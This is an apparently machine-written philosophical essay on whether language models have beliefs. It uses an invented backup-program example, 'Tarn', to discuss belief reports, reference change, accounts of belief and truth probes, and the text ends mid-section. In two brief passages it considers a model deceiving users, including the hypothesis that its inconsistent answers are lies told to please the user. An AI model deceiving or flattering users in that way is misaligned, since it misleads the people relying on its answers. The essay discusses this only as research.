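# Whether language models have beliefs, and what reports of those beliefs mean when their words change meaning

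## What a belief report about a language model says

A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that p", such as "Kai believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites". People use these reports to explain and predict what other people do, and now also apply them to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user complains that the assistant believes a shop is still open. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that deception requires *knowingly* misleading someone, so a safety researcher wants to know whether a model believed the false statement it produced. Philosophers disagree about whether such reports are ever true of a model. Even if some are, it is often unclear what they describe and what the words after "that" contribute to their meaning.

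### Models, propositions and attitudes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training sets the numbers that define the function, called weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the mechanism. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. The vectors produced along the way, called activations, differ from text to text. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so everything in the context (the user's messages, the operator's instructions, the answer so far) can affect the next token.

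Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a vast body of text, then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. Improvements now come increasingly from this later stage, called post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international assessment of that name. Fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model. It changes the model's weights, and a developer may save many versions along the way, called checkpoints, and sell several of them under one product name.

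What a person believes is a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines propositions as whatever sentences express. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same thing, so they express the same proposition, which is true or false. A propositional attitude is the mental state of having a stance on a proposition. If Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years and someone else hopes or fears that it will, they have different attitudes toward the same proposition. Attitudes can also have degrees. For example, someone whose credence in rain today is 0.25 gives it a probability of one in four.

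Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing both which propositions it represents and what attitudes it has toward them. A researcher who finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active inside a system does not yet know whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". If the researcher finds a complete proposition, such as "a war has broken out", they still have to learn whether the system believes it or has it as a goal.

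Most beliefs are inactive most of the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. The belief may be at the front of her mind while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and it is then occurrent, or active. Otherwise it is a standing, or dispositional, belief. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers prefers the word "judgment" for the active state, and in a neural network he places standing attitudes in the weights and active ones in the activations. In an example from Beckmann and Butlin, a model's association between Michael Jordan and basketball exists only in its weights until it processes the text "Michael Jordan plays". Its layers then combine the activations for "Michael" and "Jordan", retrieve the associated feature *plays basketball* from the weights, and pass it on to the last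 position, where it makes "basketball" the likely next token.

The division is not entirely clean, because a conversation can supply a fact that training never did. Suppose a user mentions in her first message that her server runs Linux, and twenty messages later the model's advice still takes account of it. In between, the information is in the context and in stored activations, mostly unused but available, while the weights contain nothing about her server. The information works much like a standing belief until the conversation ends.

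### Subject, verb and that-clause

"The model believes that p" can be wrong in three places. The subject may be the wrong thing, or not the sort of thing that has beliefs. The verb may be wrong, because the thing is in some state other than belief. Or the that-clause may be wrong, because it doesn't identify what the thing believes.

People who say "the model" seldom specify which of several things they mean. Strictly, the model is a function, an architecture with a set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin set out Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting it as the subject of belief: it is an abstract object that need never run on any machine, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single server handles many conversations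 at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, on whatever machines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers instead favours a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation, which would persist even if the provider switched to a different model halfway.

Beckmann and Butlin dispute that step, and their reason bears on any comparison between versions. For each token it processes, a model stores vectors that its attention layers look up later. In Llama 3 70B, which they put at no more than a twentieth of the size of frontier systems, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to these stored vectors (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). A different model cannot use the stored vectors and has to build its own from the transcript. They give the example of Claude finding a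 rhyme for a line ending in "grab it". Claude activates a feature for "rabbit" before it has produced any of the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If another model takes over after "His hunger", that plan is lost, and the line may well end in "habit". They conclude that a conversation that switches models in this way contains two successive minds.

However, a move between servers that run the *same* weights usually involves rebuilding the vectors too, and they don't think this threatens the virtual instance view, since the rebuilt states are almost identical to the old ones. A lightly fine-tuned successor is an intermediate case, because it has different weights but may rebuild states with much the same content. Their argument is weak here because it doesn't establish how much similarity is enough.

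Personas are another candidate for what holds the belief. Beckmann and Butlin use the word for stable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that post-training aims to produce. They cite work by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the internal direction separating true claims from false ones depended on the persona. If that holds up, the same weights can treat a claim as true in one persona and false in another, so "the model believes that p" is incomplete until the speaker says which persona they mean.

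How much the choice between weights and instance matters is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder tested it. They gave two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, questions with uncertain answers, such as whether a particular player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case, they had the model write five separate stretches of reasoning and asked it several times after each one for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with which stretch of reasoning preceded them. (The intraclass correlation was around 0.5; at 0 the reasoning text would make no difference, and at 1 it would fix the answer completely.) Yet answers given after one stretch still helped to predict decisions made after another, so the instances also shared something that came from the weights and the case.

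This is a share of the variation, not its size, and the questions were open. On a fact that appears thousands of times in the training text, two instances may hardly differ. So it seems reasonable to treat reports of what a model learned in training as being about the weights, and reports of what it concluded in a conversation as being about the instance.

Whether "believes" is the right verb for a language model depends on what belief is. Some philosophers require an internal representation that plays the right part in reasoning and action, while others require only behaviour that can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss models mainly in terms of representations and reach a tentative conclusion. Role-play makes the question harder. A model playing a medieval physician will affirm that illness comes from an imbalance of humours, but few people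 would report this as the model's belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) takes up Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realized it. To leave open whether a system has real beliefs, Chalmers also uses the term *quasi-believes*. A system quasi-believes that p if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes p.

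A belief report with a clear subject and the right verb can still go wrong in its that-clause. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, is Lois Lane before she discovers who Superman is. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false, even though the reports differ only in which name they use for the same man.

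### The Tarn example

In this invented case, the trouble also lies in a name. Tarn is a backup program. A language model whose training text included Tarn's manual and publicity accepts the sentence "Tarn encrypts its backups". Here "accepts" refers only to behavior an observer can check. The model answers yes when a user asks whether Tarn encrypts its backups, and it recommends Tarn for its encryption when somebody needs to store medical records. Ines, who looks after a small firm's servers, tells a colleague, "The model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups." She repeats the sentence a year later, and the model's weights have not changed.

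- Variant one: the name stays put. "Tarn" is the name of the same program at both times. Its developers might even have removed the encryption during the year. The model's belief would then be false, but Ines's report would be no less accurate, because the truth of a belief report depends on whether the subject has the belief and not on whether the belief is true.
- Variant two: the name passes to another program. The company behind Tarn closes, and a second firm buys the name for a product of its own, which stores backups in plain text. By the end of the year almost everyone who writes "Tarn" means the second firm's product. Call the two programs old Tarn and new Tarn.
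- Variant three: the program never existed. The company announced Tarn, published the manual ahead of release, and went bankrupt before anyone had written the software.

The training text, the weights and every answer the model gives could be identical in all three variants. If Ines's report is accurate in one variant and inaccurate in another, the difference must come from outside the model.

### Two meanings of "reference shift"

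A word's reference is its relation to the thing or kind it stands for. "Reference shift" can mean two different things, which are easy to mix up in variant two.

In 1892, the logician Gottlob Frege proposed that a verb such as "believes" changes what the words after it stand for. In "Superman is strong", the name stands for the man. In "Lois believes that Superman is strong", it stands for the name's usual sense, which is the way the name presents the man. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have different senses, so for Frege they stand for different things after "Lois believes that". "Lois believes that Superman is strong" can therefore be true while "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is false. This shift is called *oblique reference*. It depends only on a word's position in a sentence, so no time has to pass for it to happen, and the same speaker can use the name in the ordinary way a moment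 later.

The other, *reference change*, happens when a word comes to stand for something else over time, as "Tarn" does in variant two. It affects the word wherever people use it, in plain sentences as well as in that-clauses. On Frege's theory, "Tarn" has oblique reference in Ines's report on both occasions and in all three variants because it follows "believes that", but it undergoes reference change only in variant two. The two claims are also independent. Some of Frege's critics hold that a name stands for the same thing inside a that-clause as outside it, and they can still agree with everyone else that a name can come to stand for something different.

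### De re and de dicto

Many belief reports have two readings. A *de re* report is about a particular thing, however the believer thinks of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Sally sees a man laughing across the room and thinks "He is happy", without recognising that he is her brother. "Sally's brother is such that Sally believes that he is happy" is still true. A *de dicto* report gives the belief in the believer's own terms. For example, "Ralph believes that there are spies" can be true de dicto even if Ralph suspects nobody in particular. The usual test is to replace one name or description of the thing with another. A true de re report stays true, but a true de dicto report may become false. "Sally believes that her brother is happy" would be false as a de dicto report of her thought about the laughing man.

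W. V. Quine, who drew attention to the ambiguity in 1956, doubted that a belief report can leave out how the believer thinks of the person or thing in question. In his example, Ralph knows Ortcutt as the town's respected mayor. Ralph has also seen a figure in a trench coat sneaking about at night and takes him for a spy, without realising that he is Ortcutt. Quine thought that whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy depends on how one identifies Ortcutt, which leaves nothing for a report about Ortcutt himself to state. A model could be in Ralph's position if its training text described one program under two names and never connected them.

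Having a belief about a particular thing also takes more than a description that fits it. Suppose Sally has general reasons to think that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person happens to be Bill. It seems wrong to say that she believes, of Bill, that he is happy, since Bill himself plays no part in her thinking. Whether a manual and some publicity put a language model in a better position than Sally to have beliefs about a particular backup program depends on what the model's words refer to.

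If they do, Ines's sentence has a de re reading in variant two, on which the model believes of old Tarn that it encrypts its backups. She can say this truly after the sale as well as before, whatever anyone calls the program by then. On the de dicto reading, the word "Tarn" itself matters, and so does whether the model still uses it as she does. In variant three there is no program for the model to have a belief about, so only the de dicto reading could make her report true.

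## Accounts of belief and what they imply for language models

The model in the Tarn example accepts the sentence "Tarn encrypts its backups" in its answers and advice. Philosophers who agree about this behaviour can still disagree about whether the model believes the sentence, because they disagree about what belief is. Some think such behaviour is enough if it is extensive and coherent. Others also require conscious experience, goals, an internal representation with the right function, or an ability to respond to evidence as a believer should.

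### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that having a belief is nothing more than having a suitable collection of dispositions, which are tendencies to do something in certain conditions. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous says so when the subject comes up, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them, and thinks less of the taste of a friend who wears them. These tendencies hold only other things being equal, since a tactful person may keep quiet. Some of the dispositions concern behaviour, some concern conscious experience, and others are cognitive, such as the tendency to form a further belief that follows from the first. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. On his view, a person who acts, feels and thinks like an extravert in all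 sorts of situations is an extravert, whatever their brain is like inside.

His main argument is practical. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different internal architecture, so somebody proposes saying that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, because they rely on it to decide which birthday presents to avoid, and they would use that word as they use "believes" now.

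On this account, a being with no conscious experience could at most be an in-between case of believing. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, had already used that category for people of whom it is neither quite right to say that they have a belief nor quite right to say that they lack it. He expects experts to disagree about AI consciousness for a long time, so he defines a substitute, belief*, that leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that p if:

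- it consistently outputs p, or something close to it, in answer to direct questions about p;
- it frequently outputs p where p is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely outputs a denial of p, a claim not to know, or a denial of something that plainly follows from p;
- when p and its other beliefs* plainly imply q, and q matters to what comes next, it commonly outputs q or enters a state that makes q more likely later;
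- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against p.

Ines could check all of this by prompting the model. For example, she might say that a thief has taken a drive containing a clinic's backup, made with Tarn, and ask what the clinic should do. If the model treats the records as readable by anyone who plugs in the drive, it fails the fourth condition, even though it answers yes when asked directly about encryption.

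In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that models of the time did not generally meet his conditions, though they came close for common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Later models have replaced the ones he tried, so the slip about cobalt is poor evidence about current systems, but his way of framing the problem still applies to them. A model may have the belief* that Paris is the capital of France and no belief* about manganese's neighbours, so nobody can settle the question for a whole model at once, and Ines would have to test the specific claim about Tarn.

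Krzysztof Posłajko shares Schwitzgebel's view that belief has no hidden essence but requires more of a believer. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* (2026), he imagines a robot that is roughly a chatbot combined with a Roomba. It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to pursue goals that someone else has set, but it has no motives or plans of its own. Posłajko thinks these dispositions may be too limited to count as belief, which in people is closely tied to wanting and planning. He points out that Daniel Dennett, who had argued for years that machines could have beliefs, came to call current language models "counterfeit people".

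Schwitzgebel would answer that a belief attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. In his example, a nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer and somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. Saying that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer explains what it did, whether or not it has ambitions of its own. This answer seems right for the robot and for Ines, who only wants to know what advice her users will get. It is less convincing for someone who wants to know whether a system is deceiving them, because the system's motives are then a major part of the explanation.

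### Belief as what makes sense of behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain sufficiently complex behaviour. On this view, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Because each depends on the other, an interpreter has to work out both together.

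The philosophers who developed this approach in the 1970s disagreed about what evidence an interpreter can use. Chalmers quotes David Lewis's version, in which an interpreter knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's interpreter would know only Karl's behaviour. The difference matters in practice for language models, because a developer can record every weight and activation, which Lewis would allow as evidence and Davidson would not. It is largely theoretical for people, since nobody has a complete physical description of anyone.

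Decision theory has a precise version of the idea. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder appeals to a theorem of Leonard Savage about an agent who chooses between acts without knowing which state the world is in. If the agent's preferences are coherent enough, there is a probability P for each state and a utility u for each outcome such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. In the simplest case, the expected utility of an act f is the sum over all states s of P(s) × u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. The probabilities in P are then the agent's beliefs. Wilder also recommends work by Goldstein and Lederman on applying related philosophical ideas to language models. According to these ideas, an interpreter should credit a system with the beliefs it ought to have, given its purposes, information and capabilities.

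Beliefs and desires have to be inferred from behaviour together. Suppose recommending Tarn for medical records is worth 1 to a model if Tarn encrypts its backups and −9 if it doesn't, and recommending nothing is worth 0. If p is the model's credence that Tarn encrypts its backups, a recommendation has the expected value p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. An observer who knows these values and sees the model recommend Tarn can infer a credence above 0.9. But if a wrong recommendation is worth −1 instead of −9, the same behaviour shows only a credence above 0.5. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to see what the model does when the stakes change.

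One objection is that a language model hardly acts, since it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a human who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had earlier played the responder. ChatGPT-4 did not change its offers, but asked for less as responder after a turn as proposer. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, are better evidence. They break a task into steps, write code, run tests and change the plan when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code.

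Goldstein and Levinstein list reasons for caution about agents, including that users supply the goals and that each session starts without memory of earlier ones. They also cite Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, rather than a unified ranking of goals. The point about users seems the weakest, because an accountant who cares nothing for a client's business still has beliefs about its books. The lack of memory also matters less where an agent can save notes for its next session.

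Shanahan and others have observed that slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as serving one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein take this instability seriously and suggest two possible replies. Each session may be a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. Or the model may have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its shifting answers may be lies that say little about what it believes. The second reply needs evidence beyond the answers themselves, because if an interpreter may explain away any awkward answer as a lie, no answer could ever count against the attribution.

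### Belief as an internal representation

Representationalists hold that to believe that p is to have an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role in reasoning and action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly think of beliefs as things that are in some sense contained in the mind. The evidence that language models have internal states that represent p is much stronger than the evidence that those states play the right causal role.

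The best-known evidence comes from a small model called Othello-GPT. Its developers trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules, and it learned to produce legal moves. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, to guess whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In another test, the developers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games. The model played just as well in games that began with that move, so it had not simply memorised games.

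A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of activations that contain only the list of moves in a game of Othello. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules during its own training and work out the board from the moves. To rule this out, researchers alter the activations. If they change the part that seems to mark a square as black so that it marks the square as white, and the model's next moves change to fit the altered board, then the model was using that information.

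Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet this causal condition and several others that philosophers have placed on representation, including that the representations have a structure like that of what they represent. They answer the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", trained only to predict the next word, by pointing out that representing the world may be the best means of prediction. For example, a grasp of physics helps in predicting the words of a physics textbook. *Still no lie detector for language models (2025)* likewise rejects recent arguments that models cannot have beliefs. (The objection that words learned from text alone never connect with things is about reference.)

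Some researchers, however, think that Othello-GPT gets from board positions to moves by using thousands of one-off rules and few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this would make its behaviour look less psychological. They treat representation as a matter of degree and place language models well above a Roomba.

A representation must also function as a belief to count as one. A model could represent that Tarn encrypts its backups without believing it, as when writing an advertisement, a joke or a list of common errors, so some philosophers would also require the model to mark certain representations as true and use that mark in deciding what to write. Whether models do this is disputed, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs (2024)* proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria. Instability is a problem here too, since a state that guides a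 model's answers under one wording but not another is a doubtful belief. Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect a model's internal states completely and still have much to learn about them.

Schwitzgebel objects that representationalism makes belief depend on details of architecture that might be peculiar to humans or mammals. An alien that recoiled from plaid dungarees and thought less of anyone who wore them would find them hideous, even if it had nothing like a human system of representations. A representationalist can reply that the account need not mention neurons or any particular format, only states with contents and causal roles. That answers much of the objection, but a system could still have all the right dispositions for believing p without any single state that represents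 p.

### Belief and its norms

Suppose Tarn doesn't encrypt its backups, but Ines assumes that it does for the sake of a cost estimate. She hasn't made a mistake by assuming this, but she would have if she *believed* it. Some philosophers conclude that part of what makes a state a belief is that it counts as a mistake if it is false.

Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three views: belief has no norms, it has a norm only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, or it has a norm in some stronger sense. She argues that language models, given their structure, can have beliefs only if belief has no norms. This conclusion is ambitious because it rules out beliefs in language models even on the second view, which commits its defenders to very little.

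Grace Helton's work suggests one argument for the conclusion that language models lack beliefs, and Goldstein and Levinstein set it out in two premises. First, anyone who holds a belief is obliged to give it up given strong evidence against it. Second, nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. It follows that only something able to revise its beliefs has any. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so it seems unable to revise anything it learned in training.

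Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. A model that has seen two examples of a task often does better on a third, and they cite a study in which GPT-2 improved with further examples much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. They admit that this reply may work only for the active beliefs of a conversation, not for the standing beliefs in the weights. That is a large concession for a case like Tarn, because a user could get the model to change its answer by showing it an unencrypted backup file, and the next user would still get the old answer. The developers can change that answer by retraining the model, but then they are changing its weights from outside, which hardly counts as the model responding to evidence.

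Other norms require only that a believer's attitudes fit together. A person should not believe both p and its negation, and their credences in the two should add up to 1. These coherence norms are easier to apply to a model than a norm of truth, because they require no comparison with the world. If a model outputs that Tarn encrypts its backups and, a paragraph later, that anyone with the drive can read them, an observer can fault the model for inconsistency without knowing which claim is correct.

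Posłajko, discussing human reasoning, draws a distinction that bears on whether a model is under a norm or merely falls short of a standard that people apply to it. A norm is in force if people can judge behaviour by it. It is prescriptive if somebody ought to follow it, which he takes to require that they could decide to. Coherence norms are plainly in force for language models, but this is a weak condition, since a railway timetable can contradict itself too. Requiring that a believer could decide to follow a norm is too strong, because a dog can expect food in its bowl without having made any decision about how to reason.

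On a more plausible, intermediate view, a system is answerable to coherence or truth in a stronger sense than a timetable is if its own workings tend to correct its states when they conflict with each other or with evidence. Language models do this to some extent when a user points out a contradiction. Training can also favor true outputs. Next-token prediction rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true, but later training may also reward correct answers. When it does, the states that survive training do so partly because they lead to true outputs. A philosopher who thinks that belief has a strong norm may object that the developers are following the norm here, not the model. How much that matters depends on whether a believer must follow the norm itself or need only be the product of something that enforces it.

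### Generalized attitudes

Chalmers proposes to avoid much of this debate by using *generalized propositional attitudes*, which include beliefs and desires but also similar states of systems that may have no mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. It probably has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but describing it this way helps explain why the heating comes on. Researchers already speak of an AI system's models, goals and probabilities. These words are less contested than "belief", "desire" and "credence" because few people think that having a goal requires a mind.

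Chalmers also allows attitudes whose content no sentence can quite express. For example, a mouse may find its way using something like a map, which can be accurate or inaccurate. He expects researchers to refine or replace the familiar categories as they learn more, in keeping with Patricia and Paul Churchland's complaint that belief and desire are crude terms.

A concept of belief that covers thermostats can still be informative about language models. A thermostat has one kind of representation and one goal, and a short description of its wiring predicts its behaviour as well as attributing beliefs to it does. Attributing beliefs is more useful for a chatbot, because no comparably short description predicts what it will advise a clinic about its backups. Chalmers accepts that it will take work to define the conditions for each attitude and to show what it explains.

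Another objection is that a single neutral word like his "quasi-belief" may encourage people to think of the model's state as a slightly weaker form of human belief, when it may match human belief closely in one context and hardly at all in another. One can reply that the prefix only sets aside whether the state is real belief and implies no particular degree of likeness. That is a fair defence of the definition, but readers will need reminding of it.

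The neutral vocabulary is also not enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether a system can be harmed. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one common view, something can be harmed because it has desires that can be satisfied or frustrated. Knowing that a system has goals in the sense that a thermostat does would not help us decide whether it can be harmed.

### Which thing has the belief

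Which account of belief we adopt affects whether we count the weights, one running conversation or a character as the believer. A bare model is the next-token function alone, with no tools, senses or body. People ordinarily attribute beliefs to agents whose dealings with the world can show them to be wrong. A bare model asked about Tarn produces a likely continuation but cannot check whether it is true. On this argument a bare model is not a believer, but the case for belief improves as developers build the model into larger systems. An agent that runs Tarn, opens the backup file, finds readable text and withdraws its recommendation has checked a claim against the world. The believer is then the whole system, including the weights and tools.

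Role play presents another difficulty. An actor playing Macbeth speaks as if he sees a dagger, but nobody thinks he believes it is there. On Schwitzgebel's account, a method actor preparing to play a lover of plaid dungarees may still find them hideous, because the role only masks his dispositions, which return afterwards. The same could be true of a model playing a medieval physician. If a user interrupts to say that her chest really hurts, and the model drops the role and tells her to call an ambulance, the role had only masked its ordinary dispositions. If it keeps recommending bloodletting, the comparison with an actor is much weaker.

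The comparison with an actor is limited because the actor has a life outside the theatre, whereas the helpful assistant to which the model returns is itself a character that post-training produced. One could conclude that there are only roles and no believer. An interpretationist may instead conclude that some of the characters are believers. On a realist version of interpretationism, the assistant has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour in a way that nothing simpler does. The character could also persist while several running copies of the model take turns producing it, provided that its psychology carries over.

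Chalmers's own candidate, a virtual entity that lasts as long as the thread of a conversation, is close to this. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still a real object that a customer can add things to and return to. The comparison shows that something spread across many machines can be one real thing, but not that it can have beliefs, since the cart has none. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and offers no account that includes phenomenology, or conscious experience. This is a serious gap for anyone who thinks that belief requires experience, because it is unclear how to look for experience in a thread.

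### Whether people mean it literally

Researchers often go further than Ines and report numbers, for example that a model has a credence of 0.9 that Tarn encrypts its backups. Chalmers refers his readers on credence to Keeling and Street, who distinguish three questions about such reports. The semantic question is what the reports mean, the metaphysical question is whether the model has any state for them to describe, and the epistemic question is whether researchers' methods reveal what that state is.

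The semantic question is whether researchers mean these reports literally. If they do, they intend to state a fact about the model and could be wrong. They seem to mean them literally, since they test the reports against further data and withdraw those that don't fit, which nobody would do with a figure of speech. The main alternative is that people are playing along with a fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, uses make-believe to explain conversation with chatbots. His subject is the chatbots' own words, but somebody could treat belief reports the same way. On that view, "the model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups" would be like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is acceptable within the story but false outside it. This view fits some casual uses, but it fits Ines's report badly because she is giving her colleague information that he may act on.

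A credence report can be meant literally and still be false. Models may have no credences, and even if they do, the usual methods may fail to measure them. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, read off the probability it gives to the token "yes", or rephrase the question several times and count how often it answers yes. If the results are 90%, 0.99 and seven times out of ten, at most one of them is the model's credence, and possibly none is. A literature of literal, careful credence reports could therefore be mostly false because of faulty measurements, whichever account of credence is right.

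### Disputes about models and disputes about the word

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts an exchange she overheard. A speaker explained that his group gave language models a series of medical decisions and inferred the models' values from the beliefs they reported. Someone in the audience objected to the word "beliefs" because it is unclear that models have beliefs as people do. The speaker answered that it is also unclear what people's beliefs are, or whether they are consistent. At that point, neither had made a claim about a model's behavior that the other would deny.

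As a rough test, such a dispute is about the word "belief" if both sides would still disagree after learning everything about how the model behaves, what happens inside it and whether it is conscious. Even if Schwitzgebel and Posłajko agreed on all of a talking Roomba's dispositions, they would still disagree about whether these amount to belief. A representationalist and a dispositionalist would also still disagree about whether a model has beliefs about Tarn, even if both knew that it answers questions about Tarn perfectly by using thousands of unconnected rules. Disputes over whether belief has to be conscious, and whether a believer must be able to follow norms, are also about the word.

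Other disagreements are about the models themselves, and researchers can resolve them without deciding what belief is. They can test whether a model's answer about Tarn survives rewording, whether the model works out what follows when a drive goes missing, whether an internal state found by a probe affects the output, and whether evidence in one conversation affects the next. Whether a model is conscious is also a question about models, but there is no agreed way to answer it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace many disputes over what these systems can do to underlying disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. People who treat such a dispute as purely empirical will keep running experiments that cannot settle it.

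Disputes about the word can still matter. Posłajko thinks that, because belief has no hidden essence, people may refuse to call robots believers if doing so wouldn't serve their social and moral aims. Schwitzgebel expects people to tire of pronouncing the asterisk in "belief*" and drop it, until the looser use is simply what "belief" means. If he is right, the meaning of a belief report can change without any change in the model, in Tarn or in the name "Tarn". Ines might say "The model believes that Tarn encrypts its backups" this year, when the sentence is at best borderline true, and again in twenty years, when it is plainly true because "believes" has changed meaning.

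## Tests for whether a model has stable belief states

Ines could ask her model about Tarn in fifty different ways and check whether the answers are consistent. With access to the weights, she could also look for an internal state that represents "Tarn encrypts its backups" as true. Interpretationists and dispositionalists care mainly about the pattern of answers, while representationalists need evidence of the internal state.

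### How a truth probe works

A truth probe takes a model's activations as input and gives a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to show how far the model treats a sentence as true. It never receives the sentence itself. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe:

1. Collect sentences whose truth value is known. One of their sets has 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
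2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations at the last token in a chosen layer. The last token is the one place that can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 32 layers, the result is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Train the probe on 70% of the sentences. It subtracts the average vector from each vector h and computes σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training adjusts the weights w until the output is near 1 for true sentences and near 0 for false ones. These weights define a *truth direction*, and the output depends only on how far the activations lie along it.
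4. Test the probe on the remaining 30%, and then on other kinds of sentence.

The usual score is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher number than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one.

A high score shows that the activations carry information about truth, but the model may not use it. As with Othello-GPT, researchers can check whether it does by changing the activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, describes how Marks and Tegmark did this. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Then they replaced the part of the activations that seemed to encode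 truth with its opposite and asked again. If such changes systematically make a model's answers worse, the model was probably relying on that part.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside models because the standard ways of measuring human belief don't work on them. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think. A model can't receive money, and it is unclear whether a model would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

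Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. A model could be trained only on an encyclopedia with every fact changed to fit one consistent fictional world. It might mark sentences as true exactly when they hold in that world, on every subject, and answer questions accordingly. Its representation would then fail only the accuracy requirement. This model arguably has false beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that requiring *reasonable* beliefs might be more appealing philosophically. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help to explain a model's success. They make a possible exception for models trained on specially prepared text, which would include models whose developers implant false facts on purpose.

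Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. Suppose a model marks simple sentences correctly on all subjects and relies on those marks, but marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false. If it makes such errors only on reworded sentences, a test set of plain facts won't reveal them, and the representation will fail only the coherence test.

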